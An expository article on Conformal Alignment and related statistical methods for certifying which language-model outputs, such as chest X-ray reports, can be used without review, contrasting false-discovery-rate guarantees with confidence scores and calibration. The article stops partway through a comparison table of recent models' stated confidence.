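# Zhimei Ren's case for statistical guarantees over confidence scores in trusting AI outputs

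## Why does Ren say a confidence score is not enough?

Zhimei Ren is a statistician at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Ren completed a PhD at Stanford in 2021 under Emmanuel Candès, then spent two years as a postdoc with Rina Foygel Barber in Chicago. Ren works on distribution-free inference (methods whose guarantees hold whatever the distribution of the data) and selective inference (drawing valid conclusions about cases chosen after looking at the data). Ren has applied both to foundation models, the large pre-trained models, such as language models, that people use for many tasks. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) ask which of a model's outputs a user can rely on without checking each one. The argument belongs to all three authors, who are listed alphabetically.

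Their leading example is a hospital where a model writes a report for every chest X-ray. In slides for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Gui and colleagues give the shortage of radiologists as the motivation, so having an expert reread every report would not solve the problem. The hospital wants to send some reports straight to the treating doctors and the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A report counts as "aligned" if it agrees closely enough with the one an expert would have written (the word has nothing to do with a model's goals here). A new scan has no expert report to compare with, so the hospital needs another way to judge the model's report. The obvious candidate is a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be right.

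### The scores in use

One such number comes from having the model evaluate its own answer. The user shows the model a question and the answer it gave, offers the options "True" and "False", and records the probability the model assigns to "True". Researchers at Anthropic introduced this score in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found its calibration encouraging across a range of tasks, though a related score for whether the model knows an answer at all did worse on new tasks.

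Other scores measure how well repeated answers agree. Gui and colleagues generate 20 answers to each question in their question-answering experiments and 10 reports for each X-ray. The simplest score is lexical similarity, the average overlap in wording between the answers, but it can be low even when the answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures disagreement in meaning instead. Its method samples several answers, groups two together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and adds up the probability in each group. It then computes the entropy of the group probabilities, $-\sum p \log p$, which is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads across different meanings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with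 0.1. Ordinary entropy, which counts these as three answers, is 0.94, while semantic entropy is only 0.33 because it groups the first two.

Neither 0.94 nor 0.33 is an error rate. A model that makes the same mistake 20 times out of 20 has a semantic entropy of zero. Kuhn and colleagues judged their score by how well it predicts which answers are right, which tests how well the score ranks answers. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of most current scores, including semantic entropy and verbally stated confidence, because researchers validate them by their correlation with errors and no guarantee carries over when the model, the prompt or the subject changes.

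### What the user needs to know

Suppose the hospital selects 100 reports for use and 6 of them turn out not to be aligned. The error share in that batch is 6%. Another batch of 100 might contain 2 bad reports, or 9. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share over the randomness of the data, with the share counted as zero when the hospital selects nothing:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number selected and not aligned}}{\max(\text{number selected},\,1)}\right]$$

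Keeping the FDR at or below 5% means that, on average, no more than 5 in 100 selected reports are bad, though the proportion can be higher in a single batch.

Gui and colleagues build their case on this quantity. A hospital that uses reports unread will use some wrong ones, and a raw score does not show what share they make up. Sorting the reports by semantic entropy may well put the safer ones first, but it does not show where in the list errors reach 5%. Researchers had already built models that abstain when unsure and had measured the error rate among the remaining answers. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), for instance, evaluates models by the fraction of questions they can answer at an error level of 1% or 10%. Gui and colleagues cite this line of work and object that "rigorous control has been lacking". The hospital wants a bound that covers next month's scans, which an error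 rate measured on one test set does not provide.

This is too strong as a description of the whole field, and the paper's own appendix narrows it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used labelled images to find a cutoff for a score that ranks a trained image classifier's predictions. With high probability, the cutoff keeps the error rate among accepted predictions below a target. On ImageNet, counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the top five, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while the classifier still answered for almost 60% of the images.

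Gui and colleagues reply that this method controls the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of selections, which is slightly different from the FDR. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose two batches are equally likely, one with a single selected report, which is wrong, and one with 99 selected reports, all right. The average of the two error shares is 50%, but the ratio of expected counts is 1%. They add that the older method may be conservative, because it has to allow for every cutoff it tries. With large batches, however, the two measures will usually be close, and the 2017 guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it holds for nearly every draw of the labelled data, while FDR control holds on average over draws. The complaint applies better to the language-model work that Gui and colleagues also cite, in which models learned to abstain without any theoretical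 bound on the errors in the answers they still gave.

### Where the argument depends on calibration

If a score is calibrated, 80% of the outputs scored 0.8, for example, are right. Suppose the hospital had a perfectly calibrated score and selected every report scoring at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error share it will tolerate. A report with score $s$ is wrong with probability $1-s$, so each selected report is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. Given the scores, the expected number of wrong reports among those selected is the sum of their probabilities of being wrong, which is at most $\alpha$ times the number selected. The expected error share is therefore at most $\alpha$ in every batch, and so the FDR is at most $\alpha$ (assuming that the cases are independent). With $\alpha$ at 5% and 100 selected reports whose scores average 0.97, the hospital should expect 3 to be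 wrong.

Thresholds themselves are not the problem, since Conformal Alignment also ends by applying one. The objection must be that nobody has guaranteed that the scores are calibrated. Poor calibration is dangerous when the scores are overconfident. If they understate accuracy, the hospital selects too few reports, but the share of errors stays within bounds.

Models' overconfidence depends heavily on the task. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve language models for both an answer and a confidence value, then computed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models had an ECE near zero. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, the ECE ranged from 49% to 84%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related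 pattern, with overconfidence worst on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest. A hospital therefore could not take the good MedQA result as evidence that a model's confidence would be well calibrated on free-text reports.

Using a better model does not solve the problem either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, although two models beat the human tester. Self-evaluation also introduces a bias. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's.

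A confidence score can be useful for ranking even when it is badly off as a probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry before it tried them. The estimates averaged 61.7%, but the model resolved only 9 of the 87, or 10.3%. Still, a resolved problem had a higher estimate than an unresolved one about 71% of the time, and 4 of the 9 resolved problems were among the 17 with estimates of at least 75%. These were forecasts about problems the model itself had picked as promising, so we can infer little about finished X-ray reports from the size of the gap.

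Gui and colleagues rely on that split. They train a small model, the alignment predictor, to predict whether an output is aligned from self-evaluation, semantic entropy and the similarity measures. They write in their appendix that "popular heuristic (uncalibrated) uncertainty measures" are often sufficient inputs. They then use labelled cases to set the cutoff, so the score does not have to be correct at face value.

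### Can a user verify calibration?

One possible answer is for the hospital to test its score and, if the score proves calibrated, use the cutoff $1-\alpha$. Ren studied this question the following year with a different group, which included Barber. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), they set two requirements for a measure of calibration error. It should be testable, meaning that a user can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value implies good decisions.

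ECE is actionable because, when it is small, a user who takes the score at face value loses little compared with one who reinterprets the score in the best possible way. But it is not testable in general. A score that varies continuously almost never takes the same value twice, so a user who wants to know how often outputs scored 0.9312 are right will have at most one such output to check. The usual remedy is to group scores into bins, but this gives unstable and biased estimates. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a better estimator would not solve the problem. Any procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every possible distribution, given $n$ examples, must usually return a score that takes at most about $n^2$ distinct values on most of the data. That rules out the smoothly varying scores that logistic regression and many other standard methods produce.

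Later work has not removed this obstacle. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate the impossibility and propose a substitute measure that compares outputs that have neighbouring scores. Estimating it requires no assumptions, but it gives only a lower bound on a squared version of ECE. A high value therefore shows that a score is poorly calibrated, but a low value shows that it is well calibrated only if its errors vary fairly smoothly.

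The second measure, distance from calibration, is how far a score lies from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. It is testable but can mislead badly, as an example from Rossellini and colleagues shows when applied to X-ray reports. If three quarters of the reports are right, a score of 0.75 for every report is perfectly calibrated. Slightly lowering the score of each right report and slightly raising the score of each wrong one keeps the distance from calibration tiny, but a hospital that selects reports scoring at least 0.75 would then select all the wrong reports and none of the right ones.

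Their own proposal, Cutoff Calibration Error, uses ranges of scores instead of single values. For each interval of scores, it averages outcome minus score over all cases, counting cases outside the interval as zero. The error is the largest of these averages in absolute value. In the example just given it is about 0.19, so it detects the failure. It is testable, and actionable for decision rules that move in one direction with the score, such as "use the report if the score is high enough".

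For the hospital, the relevant interval runs from $1-\alpha$ to 1. If the Cutoff Calibration Error is at most $\delta$, the definition implies that

$$\text{error rate among selected outputs} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{\delta}{P(\text{selected})}$$

This bound weakens as the hospital selects fewer reports. It is 10% when $\alpha$ is 5%, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the hospital selects one report in five.

Certifying a $\delta$ that small takes a lot of labels. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimate is within $(20+\sqrt{2\log(1/\eta)})/\sqrt{n}$ of the truth with probability $1-\eta$. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.01 requires about five million labelled examples, and a margin of 0.05 about 200,000. The constant 20 comes from a worst-case proof, and the estimate is probably much more accurate in practice, but a hospital that wants a guarantee has to use the proven figure.

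Recalibrating the score is another option, but how well it works depends on the method. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes, can leave a score miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because the true relation may not have that shape. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing step function, brings the Cutoff Calibration Error towards zero as the number of labels grows, though the constants in the proven bound are similarly large.

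Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that the restriction to one-directional rules weakens what calibration means for a decision maker and can overlook systematic over- or underconfidence. They prove that no measure can be testable and also protect every user who acts on the exact score, and they propose that users round the score before acting on it. Their criticism matters for a general-purpose forecast, but less for a hospital with a single cutoff, because the inequality above bounds the hospital's error rate directly.

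The COLT paper therefore makes the case against confidence scores more exact. A user can verify a form of calibration that supports selection, but only with labelled examples. The proven bounds require a great many of them because they cover every interval of scores at once. The hospital cares only about the reports above one cutoff. If it has to collect labels anyway, it can use them to choose that cutoff and leave the score uncalibrated everywhere else.

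## How does Conformal Alignment turn a score into a guarantee?

Conformal Alignment chooses its cutoff by a method that statisticians first developed for hiring and drug discovery. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) use a model's predictions to pick promising candidates from a large pool while limiting the share of poor ones among those picked. Later papers call this method conformal selection. Gui and colleagues apply it to foundation models, selecting aligned reports instead of active drugs.

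### Why coverage is not enough

The method builds on conformal prediction, which gives each new case a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called coverage. Coverage is an average over all cases, so it doesn't limit the error rate among a selected group. If one selects every case whose set contains only the desired answer, more than 10% of them may be wrong, because the sets that miss the right answer may cluster among the selected cases.

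Jin and Candès demonstrate this on molecules screened for activity against HIV, only 3% of which are active. At 90% coverage, 100 of every 1,000 predictions can miss, and in their set-up every miss is an inactive molecule declared active. Even if the procedure also found all 30 active molecules, 100 of the 130 it selected, or 77%, would be wrong. In the experiment, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and the share was still above 35% at 99% coverage.

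Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, trace the problem to exchangeability, the assumption that labelled and new cases could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. A new case may be exchangeable with the labelled ones before selection, but a selected case has passed a test that many of the labelled cases would fail. They therefore compare the selected case only with labelled cases that, put in its place, would have led to the same selection. This gives a valid prediction set for the selected case but leaves the choice of cases to the user. Conformal selection chooses the cases itself and controls the errors in that choice.

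### From labels to p-values

For the hospital, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect reference data, meaning scans that have both a model's report and an expert's. Compare the two reports to get an alignment score, and count the model's report as aligned if the score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.
2. Split the reference data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the alignment predictor on the training set, using features such as semantic entropy.
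4. Run the predictor on the calibration cases and the new cases to give each one a predicted score.
5. Compute a conformal p-value for each new case.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the p-values to decide which reports to use.

The p-value measures how often bad calibration reports scored as well as the new one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of non-aligned calibration cases scoring at least as high as the new case}}{\text{calibration size} + 1}$$

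To see why this works, take 19 calibration cases and add one new case, making 20. Rank the non-aligned cases among these 20 by predicted score. If the new case is non-aligned, its p-value is its rank divided by 20, so it gets a p-value of 0.05 only if it ranks first. Under exchangeability, each of the 20 cases is equally likely to be the new one. The probability that the new case is the top-ranked bad case is therefore at most 1 in 20. The same argument gives, for any $t$ between 0 and 1,

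$$P(p \le t \text{ and the new case is not aligned}) \le t$$

This is weaker than the usual property of a p-value, because it limits only the chance that a case is non-aligned and also gets a low p-value. If 7 of the 20 cases are non-aligned, a new case that is one of the 7 has a 1 in 7 chance of ranking first, well above 5%. Jin and Candès point this out and give an example where a case that should be rejected gets a p-value of 0.05 or less more than 9% of the time. The joint property is still enough to control the FDR.

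### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Selecting every report with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ would repeat the problem with the HIV molecules, since bad reports could outnumber good ones in the selection. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule (1995) instead ties the cutoff to the number of selections. It sorts the p-values of the $m$ new cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and selects the first $k$ cases.

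Suppose 6 of the 19 calibration reports are non-aligned, with predicted scores of 0.82, 0.55, 0.44, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.10. Five new reports arrive, and the hospital sets $\alpha$ at 0.2.

| Predicted score of new report | Non-aligned calibration cases scoring at least as high | p-value | Cutoff | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Yes |
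| 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its cutoff, so the hospital uses the first four reports, even though the first p-value misses its own cutoff. A Bonferroni correction, which applies the strictest cutoff of 0.04 to every p-value, would select no reports.

Gui and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to estimating the error share at each score cutoff and taking the lowest cutoff where the estimate is at most $\alpha$. At a cutoff of 0.60, one non-aligned calibration report passes. The p-value formula adds 1 to this count, which gives a rate of 2 in 20, or 0.5 non-aligned reports among five new ones. The hospital would select four reports, so the estimated error share is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. At a cutoff of 0.25, the rate is 5 in 20 and the estimate rises to 25%, which is too high.

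Whether the hospital accepts a report therefore depends on the rest of the batch. If the other four reports had all scored below 0.10, the hospital would have had to reject the one at 0.95 as well, because its p-value of 0.05 is above the first cutoff and none of the later p-values meets its cutoff.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Gui and colleagues states that the FDR is at most $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

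- Each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other new cases.
- No two predicted scores are equal.
- The predicted scores are bounded.

Only the exchangeability condition restricts where the hospital can use the method. It holds, for example, when all the cases are independent draws from one population, or when the hospital picks the calibration cases at random from a fixed collection. A user can break ties by adding a little random noise, and can map any score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the cases. The theorem holds for any number of cases and assumes nothing about the foundation model or the shape of the data distribution. However, the predictor must be trained only on the training set, because a predictor trained on the calibration cases would treat them differently from new ones.

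The proof, which Gui and colleagues adapt from Jin and Candès, also explains why the cutoffs grow with $k$. Suppose the rule always selected exactly $k$ of the $m$ reports. A given report would then be both selected and bad with probability at most $\alpha k/m$, by the symmetry argument. Each bad selection adds $1/k$ to the error share, so each report contributes at most $\alpha/m$ on average, and all $m$ together contribute at most $\alpha$. In practice $k$ varies with the data, so the full proof leaves out one new case at a time.

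### What a bad predictor costs

The symmetry argument uses the predictor only to order the cases, and it works for any order. If the hospital's predictor produced random numbers, the guarantee would still hold, but the hospital would gain nothing from it. Non-aligned reports would be as common among high-scoring reports as among low-scoring ones. With 6 non-aligned reports in 19, the estimated error share would be near 32% at every cutoff. Given a large calibration set, the rule would find no cutoff that meets a 20% target and would select almost nothing.

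Gui and colleagues measure the method's power, the expected share of truly aligned outputs that it selects. They prove that, for independent cases and under a mild technical condition, the rule's score cutoff approaches a fixed value as the calibration set and the batch grow. This value is the lowest cutoff at which non-aligned reports make up no more than $\alpha$ of those above it. Power then approaches the share of aligned reports that lie above this cutoff, so it depends on how well the predictor separates aligned reports from non-aligned ones. According to their conference slides, the best predictor is proportional to the true probability that an output is aligned. Any score that ranks the cases in the same order would do equally well, because it gives the same p-values.

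The foundation model's error rate also limits how many reports the hospital can keep. If 24 of 100 reports are bad and the target is 10%, even a perfect ranking lets the hospital keep only the 76 good reports and about 8 bad ones. Kotte (2026) gives the general formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. If the model's overall error rate is $\mu > \alpha$, any method must withhold at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of the outputs to keep the error rate among accepted outputs at or below $\alpha$, which is 15.6% in this example.

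### An average, not a promise about one batch

Because the FDR is an average, it can be low even when one batch is very bad. Suppose the method selects nothing in nine batches out of ten, and only bad reports in the tenth. The error share is 0 in nine batches and 1 in the tenth, so the FDR is 0.1. The guarantee would hold for a hospital that set $\alpha$ at 10%, even though every report it used was wrong.

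A milder problem arises if the hospital runs the method on each report as it arrives, because the share of bad reports among those it accepts can then exceed $\alpha$. With a batch of one, the FDR is the probability that the report is both selected and bad. Jin and Ren similarly note that the false coverage rate, the corresponding measure for prediction sets, does not address selection when there is only one new case. Suppose 32% of reports are bad, $\alpha$ is 20% and the calibration set is large. The rule then allows accepted bad reports to make up as much as 20% of all arrivals. At that limit, even if the rule also accepts all the good reports, which are 68% of arrivals, 20 out of every 88 accepted reports are bad, or 23%. With a useless predictor, the figure is 32%. The theorem still holds, because each rejected report counts as a batch with no errors. To keep the error share among the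 reports it uses close to $\alpha$, the hospital should run the rule on large batches.

The average is also taken over possible calibration sets. If a hospital labels one set and reuses it all year, an unlucky set could keep the error share above $\alpha$ in batch after batch.

Gui and colleagues sometimes overstate the guarantee. They correctly write "on average" in the abstract, but in the introduction they say that "at least, say 99%" of the selected reports are guaranteed to be aligned, and they make a similar claim in the section on X-rays. Theorem 3.1 does not support either claim for a particular batch, and it does not bound the risk of any single report. In the worked example, the reports scoring 0.95 and 0.60 are both selected, though the second may be much more likely to be wrong.

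Two of the statisticians behind conformal selection have since addressed the problem. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) give an upper bound on the error share in the batch at hand that holds for every p-value cutoff at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The number of bad selections at a given cutoff never exceeds a certain count, whose distribution follows from exchangeability alone. They simulate that distribution and draw a curve high enough to stay above the count at every cutoff in 90% of cases. In a test on 30,060 pairs of drugs and biological targets, the bound held at every cutoff in 92 of 100 runs.

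The stronger guarantee comes with a looser bound. If the hospital in the worked example had fixed a p-value cutoff of 0.10 in advance, the same reasoning would give it 90% confidence that at most one of the four selected reports was bad. That is a bound of 25%, twice the 12.5% estimate from the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. A bound that covers all cutoffs at once can only be looser, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is conservative at any single cutoff.

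In return, the user can choose the cutoff $\alpha$ after looking at the results, whereas Theorem 3.1 requires it to be fixed beforehand. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who starts with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and raises it in steps of 0.05 until the rule selects at least 5% of the cases. The true error share was higher than the final $\alpha$. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) also addresses this problem, replacing p-values with e-variables, another measure of evidence.

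### Other guarantees for language models

Some methods answer every question instead of withholding doubtful answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers from a model, discard those that look poor or repeat earlier ones, and stop when they are confident that the set contains an acceptable answer. They use labelled calibration data to choose the settings for all three steps. The method guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the calibration data, these settings produce answer sets for new questions that contain an acceptable answer at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee protects a user with a single calibration set better than FDR control does.

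Gui and colleagues object that the user still has to find the right answer in the set. They ran the method on trivia questions with the model LLaMA-2-13B-chat, and over 40% of the sets held four or more distinct items. For nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set. The 40% figure probably overstates the confusion. In their example, a question about the name of a brothel in a musical, the four items are "chicken ranch" and three variants of "miss mona's", so the user has to choose between only two answers. But the objection is sound for a hospital that wants to use reports without reading them, because it cannot make even that choice.

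In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) return one answer but make it less specific. They break an output into separate claims and remove the least certain ones until all remaining claims are correct with the chosen probability. With GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. Gui and colleagues object that the answers become vague. The problem is more serious for X-rays, because a report that leaves out a true finding, or even an empty report, still counts as correct under this definition. Removing doubtful claims seems better suited to biographies or general questions, where a partial answer is still useful.

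The closest alternative is selective prediction, which uses the ratio of expected errors to expected selections. Gui and colleagues cite an old argument against this ratio: if no output is aligned, it is 100% for any method that ever selects anything, so no method can control it. This property can also be an advantage. In the example of nine empty batches and one bad one, the ratio is 100% and the FDR is 10%, and the hospital would surely rather know the ratio.

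*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error rate among accepted answers with high probability. For each uncertainty threshold, it counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass and computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. It then chooses the loosest threshold whose limit is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee assumes independent cases and covers all future answers, which suits a hospital that labels one set and then processes reports as they come in. However, certifying a 5% error rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 accepted calibration answers, even if none are wrong. Testing many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. Kotte guards against this by testing from the strictest threshold down and stopping at the first failure.

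Wang and colleagues criticise Conformal Alignment as slow and report that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule rejects many correct answers that COIN keeps. The complaint about speed is minor, because each p-value takes only a quick lookup once the calibration scores are sorted. It is more surprising that COIN keeps more correct answers, since a high-probability guarantee like COIN's is usually harder to meet than one that holds on average. This may be partly because Conformal Alignment uses some of its labels to train a predictor.

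With the same score and labels, a weaker guarantee tends to allow a method to accept more answers. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, control the ratio of expectations only in the limit of a large calibration set. At a 15% target error rate, their method accepted more answers than one using a high-probability bound, by about 6 percentage points on a conversational dataset and about 7 on medical questions. Its average error rates were 14.3% and 13.8%, but their theory does not guarantee meeting the target with a calibration set of any particular size.

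## Did the guarantee hold in experiments where self-evaluation failed?

Gui and colleagues tested Conformal Alignment on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 questions from CoQA about short passages of text, all with known answers. Two language models from Meta, OPT-13B (released in 2022) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (2023), each answered every question 20 times. Conformal Alignment then accepted or rejected the first answer.

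In each run, the method selected from 500 test questions at FDR targets between 5% and 95%. Gui and colleagues averaged the results over 500 runs. When they had 2,000 labelled questions, they used 400 to tune the input features, 1,000 to train the alignment predictor and 600 to set the cutoff.

They compared the method with a simple rule that treats the self-evaluation score (the probability of "True") as if it were calibrated and accepts an answer if the score is at least $1-\alpha$.

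### Results on the two question sets

Conformal Alignment kept the FDR at or below the target for both models and both datasets. The self-evaluation rule let through more errors than the target allowed, and on CoQA it did so at every target. It also accepted fewer of the correct answers.

The first result was nearly certain in advance, because Gui and colleagues drew the labelled and test questions at random from the same dataset. This makes the questions exchangeable, so Theorem 3.1 applies. The experiments are more informative about how many answers the method could accept. At a 5% target, its power was as high as 0.50 for LLaMA-2 but near zero for OPT-13B, so it would have accepted almost none of OPT-13B's answers even though the guarantee was valid.

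OPT-13B got about half of the questions wrong, while LLaMA-2 got less than a quarter wrong. The error rate alone does not explain OPT-13B's result, because by Kotte's formula a perfect ranking would have let the user keep about 53% of its answers at that target. The predictor did not distinguish the good answers from the bad ones well enough.

Poor ranking also explains why the self-evaluation rule did worse on both measures. An overconfident score that ranked answers well would have made the rule accept too many answers, raising its power as well as its error share. Gui and colleagues confirmed the weakness by training the predictor on one feature at a time. For OPT-13B, self-evaluation and the number of distinct meanings among the 20 answers were the two weakest features. The strongest were based on word overlap, such as how much an answer has in common with the other 19. The pattern for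 LLaMA-2 was similar.

Word overlap is cruder than semantic entropy, but it may work well here because trivia answers are only a few words long. It also requires generating 19 extra answers per question, compared with one extra query for self-evaluation.

Gui and colleagues also suggest that more powerful models may be more overconfident. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for this, and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, unlike OPT-13B, had chat training. *ConfidenceBench* cites earlier work in which training on human feedback distorted models' probability estimates, so the training may matter more than the model's ability.

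### Results on chest X-rays

For the hospital example, Gui and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They joined an image model to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and fine-tuned the pair on 43,300 examples. They then applied Conformal Alignment to reports on other scans.

The FDR again stayed at or below the target, but power was lower than on the question sets. Gui and colleagues attribute the lower power to a harder task and limited fine-tuning. In one run, the cutoff on the predicted score was 0.592. The method rejected a report scored at 0.194 that wrongly described an enlarged heart, and accepted one scored at 0.875 that correctly described clear lungs.

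This model could not provide a self-evaluation score, so there was no self-evaluation baseline. The paper's leading example therefore gives no evidence that a hospital relying on self-evaluation would have exceeded its error target.

### Was the comparison fair?

The self-evaluation rule used one score and no labels, while Conformal Alignment used labels and a set of features, so the comparison does not show whether the labels or the extra features made the difference. When Conformal Alignment's predictor used only self-evaluation, the FDR still stayed within the target, so the labels were enough to prevent the excess errors. But for OPT-13B at low targets, the method selected almost nothing with that single feature. The labels could correct the cutoff but not the ranking, so the extra power had to come from the other features.

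A stronger baseline would use the same labels to recalibrate the score. The method already includes one, because a predictor trained by logistic regression estimates the probability that each answer is aligned. A user could skip the p-values and accept every answer whose estimated probability is at least $1-\alpha$. This rule would have no finite-sample guarantee, but it might work about as well in practice. Gui and colleagues do not report that comparison.

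Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, make a similar comparison for phishing and spam detection, using 39,935 emails. They control the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate emails that the system flags. The FDR is the share of flagged emails that are legitimate, which can be much higher. In their simulation of an inbox where 2% of emails are malicious, the conformal method had a false-positive rate of 0.6%, yet about 22% of flagged emails were legitimate.

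They tried four ways of setting a cutoff for a 1% false-positive rate. The first picks a raw threshold using labelled validation emails. The second, temperature scaling, rescales the scores by a single fitted factor before picking a threshold, and the third uses isotonic regression. The fourth, the conformal method, computes p-values from a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the recall (the share of malicious emails caught).

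| Classifier | Distinct scores | Raw threshold | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.8% / 99.6% | 1.3% / 99.7% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 4.0% / 93.8% | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 1.5% / 88.7% | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

Recalibration made no difference for Claude and GPT-4o because they gave so few distinct scores. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression keep the scores in the same order and cannot separate emails with equal scores, so the cutoff fell in the same place each time. The conformal method chose a stricter cutoff from the few available, but did not rank the emails any better. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the test labels could have chosen the same cutoff on the raw scores.

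The raw threshold missed its target with Claude by a suspiciously large margin. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain a test rate of 4%. The threshold rule may have handled tied scores badly, or the validation emails may have differed from the test emails. If ties were the cause, a more careful threshold rule would have come much closer to the conformal result.

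With BERT, raw thresholds did about as well as the conformal method. Both met the target with almost the same recall. The conformal method produced fewer false alarms in the simulated inbox (58 per 10,000 emails, compared with 83), but only because its cutoff was slightly stricter. The alignment predictor of Gui and colleagues combines many features, so it should also give finely graded scores. BERT is therefore probably the better guide to how a recalibrated competing method would have done against Conformal Alignment.

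With GPT-4o, control reduced recall by 32 percentage points. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this classifier at a 1% target. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw. A user who gave Conformal Alignment a similarly coarse score would face the same problem, since Theorem 3.1 also requires the user to break ties.

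A user can combine recalibration with error control. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every low-confidence decision to a human auditor and spot-checks the rest at random. The method adjusts the confidence cutoff as the audits uncover errors. Over a long run with enough errors, this keeps the fraction of all errors that escape review close to a chosen level, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The method also recalibrates the scores along the way, but only to reduce the number of audits.

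### Are current models still overconfident?

OPT-13B and LLaMA-2 are far weaker than current models, which may not fail in the same way. Many commercial systems do not reveal the probability of "True", and in recent studies researchers mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number instead.

Models' stated confidence is still often too high. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, and found that all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap, with stated confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy. The largest gap was 59.6 points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The reasoning models in that study were much better at telling easy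 questions from hard ones. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.94 for them and 0.48 for the other models.

Results from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, make it possible to apply the self-evaluation rule to two recent models, with stated confidence as the score. Sánchez asked models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. Suppose a user wants at most 10% errors and accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least 90%:

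| Model | Documents supplied | Answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant ones only | 123 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant and irrelevant | 118 | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant ones only | 97 | 5% |
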